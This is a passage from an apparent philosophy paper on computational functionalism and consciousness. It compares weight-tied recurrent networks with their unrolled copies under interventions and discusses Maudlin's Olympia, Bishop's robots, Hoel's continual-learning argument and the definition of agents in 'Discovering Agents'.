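Suppose that each admissible intervention makes one change at one step. Setting a register then has an exact counterpart in the copy, but changing the shared gate k at step 0 doesn't, because k keeps its new value until someone changes it back. If the experimenter may combine changes, the machines match again, because the experimenter can produce all 16 possible sequences of gate settings over four steps in either one.

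| Interventions allowed | Registers compared with nodes | One shared gate compared with separate gates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs only | Same profile | Same profile |
| One change at one step | Same profile | Different profiles |
| One component held for the whole run | Different profiles | Different profiles |
| Any combination of changes at any steps | Same profile | Same profile |

The shared gate is therefore a better example for Kanai and Ma's purpose than their own register. An experimenter has to keep overriding the machine to hold a register at 0, whereas a changed gate stays changed. This difference matters because *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) describes an intervention as setting a variable and then letting the system evolve under its own dynamics. Changing k fits that description, but holding y at 0 fits only if we break it up into separate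 settings, which the copy can match. The later paper's general definition is broader and explicitly includes clamping.

The gate's advantage depends on how the engineer builds the copy. Kanai and Ma unfold a register by computing each node from earlier nodes. If we treat k as one more stored value and unfold it the same way, its settings are linked like the dated weights of the three-pass loop, so changing the earliest one changes all the later ones. That copy matches the register machine even when we allow only one change at one step. An untied copy leaves out the links between the settings, so it differs from what Kanai and Ma's method would produce.

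The number of wires needed to hold a set of nodes fixed depends on what the designer has provided. A defender of the original argument could say that holding a register is one physical act because an engineer can do it with one wire, while the copy needs a wire for each node. But a designer could give the copy one line that runs to every y node. Similarly, Hamdioui describes a counter with two stored bits that testers couldn't bring into a known state until the designer added a single clear input.

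Ma and Kanai distinguish labels, which an observer can attach to a system in any way, from the choice of interventions, which can be wrong because it can predict effects that don't appear. Calling a voltage "1" or "0" is a label in this sense. By their own standard, counting the clamp as one intervention or as three also looks more like a label than a discovery about the machine, because both descriptions predict exactly the same readings from both machines. The physical difference between one lasting register and several nodes is real, but the experimenter knew about it before counting the interventions.

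### Is a weight change admissible?

Kanai and Ma require admissible interventions to belong to the system's own physical organisation, not to an observer's interpretation of it. For them, a division of a system's physical states into groups must meet five conditions to count as the system's own. The gate setting k appears to meet all five.

| Condition | The gate setting k |
|---|---|
| Physical processes inside the system carry it from one group to another | A memory cell holds k and the gate reads it |
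| Interventions have regular, lawful effects | Changing k to 1 inverts every later result of the gate |
| Renaming the variables makes no difference | The effect is the same whether we call k a weight or a state |
| A group's causal role identifies it, not its meaning | What k does to y identifies it |
| The present group, the intervention and the input together determine the next group | This holds if the groups distinguish k = 0 from k = 1 |

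The last condition gives a positive reason to include k. If someone changes k and then leaves the machine alone, two machines with the same x, y and u but different values of k can go on to different states, so a description that omits k doesn't determine what happens next. Kanai and Ma also count a digital machine's memory as part of its physical state, and they list lesions, which are lasting changes to the mechanism, among the possible interventions. They add that a component must be "load-bearing", meaning that it contributes to what the system actually does. k meets this requirement because the machine reads it at every step.

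The companion paper gives a reason to exclude the setting k. Ma and Kanai require an organisation whose variables constrain one another. Their example of something that fails this requirement is a strip of two metals that bends as the temperature changes. The strip responds to intervention in a regular way, but it has no variables that act on each other. The registers x and y meet the requirement because each affects the other. The setting k affects both registers but neither affects it, so it seems to belong to the background, as a read-only weight does in integrated information theory. If activity in the registers could rewrite k, then k would in effect be a third register.

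The definition is also unclear about whether k = 1 belongs in the mechanism-enriched structure. Kanai and Ma build that structure only from states that the system can reach. The machine never changes k by itself, so no sequence of inputs leads from k = 0 to k = 1. They don't say whether "reach" includes states that only an intervention can produce.

The test's result depends on how the interventions are chosen. *Canonical Functionalism* says that a theory makes its substantive commitments in choosing the interventions and the length of a time step. According to Ma and Kanai, theory guides this choice and evidence constrains it, but nothing inside the system determines it. The later paper holds that the system's own organisation determines which choices are admissible, and that theory only helps researchers find them. But its discussion acknowledges that it doesn't yet offer a method for extracting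 that organisation from an arbitrary system. Without such a method, someone who counts whole-run clamps and someone who counts only dated settings can both claim to be following the machine's own organisation.

A longer list of interventions can reveal real differences between machines. He and colleagues analysed networks of five parity units, two of which nobody could record. Recordings of the other three, however long, depended only on the product of two numbers that measured how reliable the hidden units were. Setting one hidden unit once was enough to distinguish networks with the same product. Adding weight changes to the list can likewise reveal whether a machine has one gate or several, but relabelling a series of settings as one clamp gives no new data.

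### Grain and relevance

Even with a fixed list, the same system can have several acceptable descriptions at different levels of detail, or *grains*. Integrated information theory selects the grain with the highest integrated information. Kanai and Ma have no such rule and allow that a system might support consciousness at more than one grain at once. They also object to taking a computer's hardware elements as its units, arguing that a unit could be a combination of elements.

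That permission creates a problem for their example. Define "current y" in the unfolded copy as whichever y node received its value most recently. This combination of nodes changes lawfully under intervention, and together with "current x" and the input it determines the next values until the copy reaches its last step. Holding "current y" at 0 is then one intervention on one unit, and at this grain the copy and the register machine have the same organisation. The unit is less natural than a fixed mixture of hardware variables because it moves to a new node at every step, but none of the five conditions rules it out. Kanai and Ma could exclude it by requiring every unit to be a lasting physical component, but this sixth condition would assume the property that distinguishes recurrent systems from unfolded ones.

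A difference in organisation also doesn't imply a difference in experience. Kanai and Ma's theorem covers only systems with the same organisation, so it doesn't settle whether systems with different organisations can have the same conscious properties. A theory could be based on the whole mechanism-enriched structure without depending on how many gates the machine has. Kanai and Ma explicitly leave open whether the persistent register matters to consciousness.

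They also offer an approximate version of the theorem for real systems, which never match exactly. This version assumes that a small difference in organisation can make only a small difference to experience. To apply it to a tied and an untied network, we would need a measure of the distance between their organisations, and the framework permits many. If the measure compares only how the states change during an ordinary run, the distance is zero. If it also compares responses to changes in one weight store, the distance is positive, and its size depends on how much those responses count in the measure.

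The choice of grain can greatly affect practical judgements. Chandaria and colleagues built a statistical model that combines evidence about a system with degrees of belief about which level of description matters. In their illustrations for current language models, the probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on those beliefs and on how they read the evidence. They present the range to show how sensitive the result is to assumptions, not as an estimate.

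Some critics deny that causal organisation is the right kind of property to explain consciousness. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts that a system has its causal organisation independently of any observer. But it denies that the right organisation is enough for consciousness, because it identifies consciousness with the metabolism through which a living thing maintains itself. On that view, a machine could match a brain under every admissible intervention on its registers, gates and weights and still not be conscious. Kanai and Ma can include metabolism among the things their framework requires a conscious system to reproduce, but they ask the critic to explain which causal role metabolism plays and why nothing else could play it.

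## Maudlin's Olympia: can changes that never happen matter to a mind?

As long as nobody changes the weights, the weight-tied loop and its untied copy go through the same activations. If they still differ in experience because they would respond differently to a new weight, then an experience can depend on a change that never happens. *Computation and Consciousness* (Maudlin, 1989) presents the best-known argument against this kind of dependence, using an imaginary machine called Olympia. Its argument is about changes to inputs rather than weights.

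### Three claims and a lazy machine

Maudlin argues against the view that a system is conscious because of the program it runs. He states this view for Turing machines, which read and write symbols on a tape. A *machine table* lists, for every internal state and every symbol, what the machine would write, where it would move and which state it would enter next. To run a program, a machine must be disposed to follow the whole table, including entries that a particular run never uses.

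He argues that three claims can't all be true:

1. For any conscious experience, there is some program and some starting tape such that every machine running that program on that tape has the experience.
2. Only a system that performs a nontrivial computation can have the experience.
3. What a system experiences during a period depends only on its physical activity in that period, so an inert object that never interacts with it makes no difference.

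Someone who thinks that programs produce experiences must accept the first two claims. Maudlin finds the third hard to deny, because pains happen at particular times and stimulating a brain area produces an experience at that time. He asks how little a machine can do while still running the program. He doesn't rely on the feeling that a machine made of beer cans couldn't have a toothache, since he finds it just as baffling that neurons can have one.

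Maudlin starts with Klara, an ordinary machine that runs the program. Its tape is a row of water troughs, each full or empty. Once we know which troughs Klara visits on a particular tape, we can line them up in the order Klara visits them. Where the program returns to an earlier trough, he adds a second one further along and connects the two with a pipe. Filling or draining either trough then fills or drains the other, and he counts them as one address.

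At first, Olympia's only moving part is an arm that travels once along the row. It opens a drain where Klara would have emptied a trough and pours in water where Klara would have filled one, so on this tape it makes exactly the changes Klara would make. But the arm moves the same way whatever the troughs contain, so Olympia isn't processing information, and by the second claim it isn't conscious.

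Maudlin then adds the missing responses. Each trough gets a float, set at the water level the arm will find there on the planned run. A chain joins each float to a separate copy of Klara, frozen at the corresponding step by a block of wood between its gears. If a trough held the wrong amount of water, its float would move and pull out the block, and that copy would take over from the arm. With these additions, Olympia would do what Klara does on every tape, so it runs the same program.

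On the planned tape, no float moves and every copy of Klara stands still. The first claim implies that the finished Olympia has the experience, and the second implies that the bare arm doesn't. But the third implies that the two can't differ in experience, because the added machinery does nothing.

We can build a small Olympia from the three-pass network, which turns an input of 1 into 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. A playback device stores these three numbers and writes them out in order. Before each pass, a sensor checks the current state and starts a real loop from there if the number is unexpected. With an input of 3, the real loop takes over and correctly gives 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125. The device also responds correctly if someone overwrites a state halfway through. But if someone raises the weight of the waiting loop to 0.6, the output for an input of 1 is still 1.875, whereas an ordinary loop with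 that weight would give 2.176.

### Replies to Maudlin

One reply is that the idle machinery changes what the arm is doing, because it changes what would have happened on another tape. Maudlin answers that if we remove some pins from a pinball machine that the ball never comes near, the ball follows the same path for the same reasons, although a different shot would now end elsewhere.

He also describes two much smaller changes to Olympia. Someone could hang a thin strip of metal between the gears of each frozen copy, without touching them, so that the copy would jam if released. Or the chains could rust until they would snap instead of pulling out the blocks. In either case Olympia stops running the program, so its toothache would have to stop too, even though everything that moves still moves the same way. Similarly, cutting a synapse that carried no signals could end a person's consciousness.

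Barnes replied in *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) that Olympia doesn't compute, because the input to a computation must be an active cause of the computing, and the water in Olympia's troughs doesn't drive the arm. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, argues that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for a function and the actual computations.

Another reply is that the only dispositions that matter are those of the parts that carry out the computation. On this view, a system can run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on all of them, just as a calculator with a broken 7 key can still add 2 and 3. Olympia's extra machinery is then unnecessary, but defenders of this view have to give up the requirement that a system follow the whole machine table.

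These replies are closer to Maudlin's own position than they may seem. He prefers a functionalism of causal roles, in which only the process that actually produces the behaviour counts. He allows that running a certain program may still be necessary for consciousness, if the active parts themselves support the responses to other inputs.

The loop and its copy meet all of these conditions. The input of 1 is an active cause of 1.5, which is an active cause of 1.75. The same multiplication that turns 1 into 1.5 would have turned 3 into 2.5, so neither network needs idle machinery for other inputs. Olympia is therefore no evidence against either of them.

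### Bishop's robots

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, deletes parts instead of adding them. He begins with Alan Turing's example of a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless a brake holds it. Its machine table has two entries for each position, one for brake on and one for brake off. If we know the brake will stay off, the only possible series of positions is 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 and so on.

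Suppose that a robot is conscious because of its program, and that it keeps looking at a red square and reporting the colour. Bishop deletes the program branches that the robot doesn't take, one at a time, until the robot is clockwork that would report red whatever was in front of it. None of the deletions changes the states the robot actually goes through. Bishop finds it implausible that the experience could fade because the robot has lost instructions it never carries out, so he concludes that the clockwork robot's experience is the same as the original's.

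Bishop's final conclusion is much stronger. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had argued that we can label the successive states of any ordinary physical object as the states of an automaton. A counter running from 1 to 6, for instance, matches Turing's wheel if we label 1 and 4 as the first position, 2 and 5 as the second, and 3 and 6 as the third. Bishop infers that if the robot's program gives it experiences, then any such object has them too. He takes this to refute functionalism.

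The deletions don't take his argument that far. The clockwork robot still has an image memory that acts on its colour judgement, which acts on its speech, whereas a counter has no corresponding parts. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, holds that minds depend on patterns of causal organisation. A functionalist of this kind could accept that unused branches are irrelevant without attributing experience to a counter. Chalmers himself thinks the branches matter, because the right transitions must also be available for other inputs.

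Bishop has another argument against that requirement. Suppose damage to the link between the camera and the image memory permanently leaves a red square in the memory. The original robot would then also report red whatever it faced, and Bishop thinks its experience would stay the same, as in a hallucination. But the damaged robot would still respond if someone put a different image in its memory, so it would keep the internal sensitivity that Chalmers requires.

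Bishop also suggests that only a non-physical difference could distinguish two robots with the same history of states. Chrisley rejects this in *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, and seems right to, because deleting a branch physically alters the robot's memory. Maudlin's third claim is more careful, since it rules out only structural differences that don't affect present activity.

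### From other inputs to other weights

Olympia's arm and the clockwork robot fail to respond to other inputs, but the loop and its unrolled copy respond alike to every input and every state intervention. They differ only when a weight changes. Does a functionalist who cares how a system would respond to other inputs have any reason to care how it would respond if its weights changed?

The machine table suggests not. It specifies what would happen for each state and each input. If the weight of 0.5 is part of the table, asking what would happen with a weight of 0.6 is asking about a different table. A functionalist can therefore consider only how the system would respond to different inputs and states without being arbitrary.

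But the boundary between program and data can move, because a machine can also keep its weights on the tape. Suppose a full trough stands for a weight of 0.5 and an empty one for 0.6, and the machine reads the weight from a different trough on each of its three passes. If Maudlin's pipes join the troughs, draining the second before the run drains all three, and an input of 1 gives 2.176. If the pipes are plugged, only the second trough drains, and the output is 1.95. Maudlin doesn't discuss this case, but by his rule the joined troughs are one address and the separated troughs are three.

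During an ordinary run, the machine only reads these troughs. The water stays level and none flows through the pipes, so a plug does nothing, like the strip of metal in Klara's gears. Comparing the machine with and without plugs isolates the tie better than comparing a loop with its unrolled copy, because the loop and the copy read physically different stores even when no weight changes. With or without plugs, the troughs, readings and activations are the same.

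Anyone who accepts Maudlin's third claim has to say that plugging the pipes can't affect an experience. Someone who rejects it can say that the two machines run different programs, but that isn't enough to show a difference in experience. Maudlin presumes that infinitely many programs could make a system conscious if any could, and nothing about the plugs suggests that they replace a program that produces consciousness with one that doesn't.

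A better reason to consider changes to the mechanism comes from Klein's reply to Maudlin, *Olympia and Other O-Machines*, which takes an interventionist view of computers. On this view, a machine's basic operations are the places where one can intervene on its computing. Klein concludes that a machine that merely reproduces a fixed series of changes belongs with Turing's O-machines, even if it would behave like an ordinary Turing machine on other inputs. O-machines obtain some answers from an "oracle" in a single step without working them out. The playback version of the three-pass network shows why someone might want to test changes to the mechanism. It passes every test that changes only inputs or states, and fails only when someone interferes with the multiplication.

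That reason supports testing each pass, but not testing the tie. To find out whether pass two multiplies by a weight, we can change the weight as pass two reads it and see whether the second state changes. If pass two reads 0.6 instead of 0.5, the second state is 1.9 instead of 1.75 in both the loop and the copy. The playback device reads no weight and writes 1.75 regardless. Whether pass three would also have read 0.6 doesn't affect whether pass two multiplied anything. So a functionalist may need some facts about altered weights to distinguish computing from playback, but those facts are the same for the loop and the copy.

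Experience may also be a special case. Maudlin considers the suggestion that intelligence and understanding are more like dispositions than a toothache is, so they could depend on what a system would do. He replies that solving a problem intelligently is still an activity. It would be odd if moving Olympia's idle blocks by a few centimetres made it solve the same problem stupidly. The ability to learn is a better candidate for something that depends on what a system would do, because a system can have it without using it. A loop and its untied copy differ in that ability, even while their weights are frozen.

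### Hoel on continual learning

In a network that learns, the weight changes actually happen. Hoel (2025) argues in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* that consciousness requires learning that continues for as long as the consciousness does.

Hoel builds on the substitution problem that he and Kleiner described in *Falsification and consciousness*, and adds a second one. If a theory's predictions can never differ from what researchers infer from behaviour, no experiment could count against it. Hoel calls such a theory trivial, and an example is the view that whatever acts conscious is conscious.

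Hoel compares a language model with frozen weights to two substitutes that have essentially the same outputs: a network with one very wide hidden layer, and a lookup table. He argues that only a trivial theory could count the table as conscious, because the table has nothing of interest except its outputs. A theory that counts the model but not the table must rely on some property, such as having many layers, that differs between these systems even though their behaviour is the same. Substituting one system for another then refutes the theory. Assuming that some testable and nontrivial theory of consciousness is true, Hoel concludes that frozen language models aren't conscious.

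The untied copy could be used in the same argument. If a theory counted a frozen loop as conscious because its weights are tied, replacing the loop with its untied copy would refute the theory. On Hoel's argument, the tie is irrelevant in a frozen network, and neither network is conscious. The argument depends on the assumption that only behaviour counts as evidence, which critics of the unfolding argument reject.

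Hoel calls a system *static* if earlier inputs can't alter how it responds to a later one. A static substitute for a learning system fails any test that presents an input, lets the original learn, and presents the same input again. Someone could give the substitute a record of everything that has happened so far, but that would change its input. Hoel says language models imitate learning this way in conversation, because the whole transcript goes back in with each new message. Someone could also keep replacing the learner with new static copies, but they would have to monitor the original continually.

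A loop and its copy also stop being substitutes for each other once they learn. One step in the earlier training example moved the three-pass loop's output about twice as far as the copy's. With an input of 3, which neither network trained on, the same step raises the loop's output by 0.121 and the copy's by 0.051. This particular refutation therefore doesn't apply to a theory that treats the two learners differently.

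Hoel's proposal still gives no reason to treat the two networks differently. Both learn, and he presents continual learning as a necessary condition for consciousness, not a sufficient one. An untied network can match the loop's learning exactly if it pools its layers' updates, as Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams did. So Hoel's behavioural tests can detect whether the passes learn together, but not how many separate sets of weights store what they learn.

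The timing of learning matters more. Hoel argues that any gap in learning would let someone swap in a frozen substitute, so a theory can't predict consciousness during the gap. A network that updates its weights only after the last pass has such a gap during every run. He leaves open whether a language model could be conscious during training, partly because training may not be continual in the required sense.

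If the weights change between passes, as in the example of fast-changing synapses, the tie affects what happens during the run. The two networks' activations then differ, so a theory of consciousness could distinguish the networks without considering changes that didn't happen.

Under Hoel's definition, a system needs less to avoid being static than his talk of learning suggests. The two-register machine isn't static, because its registers retain traces of earlier inputs, even though none of its gates ever changes. A lookup table that logs its past inputs isn't static either, and a large enough one could imitate a learner over any limited series of tests. A theory that ties consciousness to changing synapses would face the original problem again, because it would distinguish a brain from a table that learned to do the same things.

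Hoel acknowledges that he has excluded only static substitutes. He suggests that a stronger kind of learning, one that works without reading or writing a separate memory, might exclude more. A digital loop that fetches its weight from a memory cell wouldn't qualify, whether or not it was tied.

### Agents that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

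The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips on ice and goes the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Choosing right therefore gets the mouse to the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the cheese were usually on the left and the mouse could learn this, it would start choosing left. The mouse is an agent because it would adapt in this way, even if nobody ever moves the cheese, so a change that never happens does matter here.

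However, this definition concerns changes to mechanisms in the world, while the loop and its copy differ in how they respond to changes in their own weights. When the weights are frozen, neither network's policy can adapt if its actions start to have different effects. Similarly, a thermostat would keep following its old rule if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. *Discovering Agents* does count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, because the designers would have made it differently if they had known about the rewiring. It also generally counts the process that trains a network as an agent, but not the resulting frozen policy. Tying the weights therefore makes no difference to whether a frozen network is an agent.

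The loop's weight at pass two changes whenever its weight at pass one does because of how the machine is built, not because of what the second state brings about. A test in *Discovering Agents* distinguishes this tie from adaptation. The mouse would stop adjusting to the location of the cheese if its choices no longer affected where it went. But the weight at pass two would still follow the weight at pass one even if the second state had no effect on anything.

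In a learning network, the tie can limit which changes the system adapts to. Take the two-pass version of the network with an input of 1, and suppose that training rewards it for getting its output as close as possible to a target. The outputs are

1 + w + w² for the loop and 1 + w₂ + w₁w₂ for the untied network.

The loop's lowest possible output is 0.75, which it gives when w is −0.5. Let the target be 0.75 and let every weight start at −0.5. *Discovering Agents* assumes that an agent finds its best available policy, so suppose that training does too. If the target moves to 1, both networks adapt, for instance by setting w to 0 in the loop and w₂ to 0 in the untied network. If it moves to 0.5 instead, the loop's best policy is still to keep w at −0.5, but the untied network can reach the target by changing w₂ to −1.

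Both training processes are agents, because adapting to one such change is enough. The untied process can adapt to more such changes, as long as its weights can change separately. If it pooled its updates so that its weights stayed equal, it would have the same limit of 0.75 as the loop, however many stores it used.
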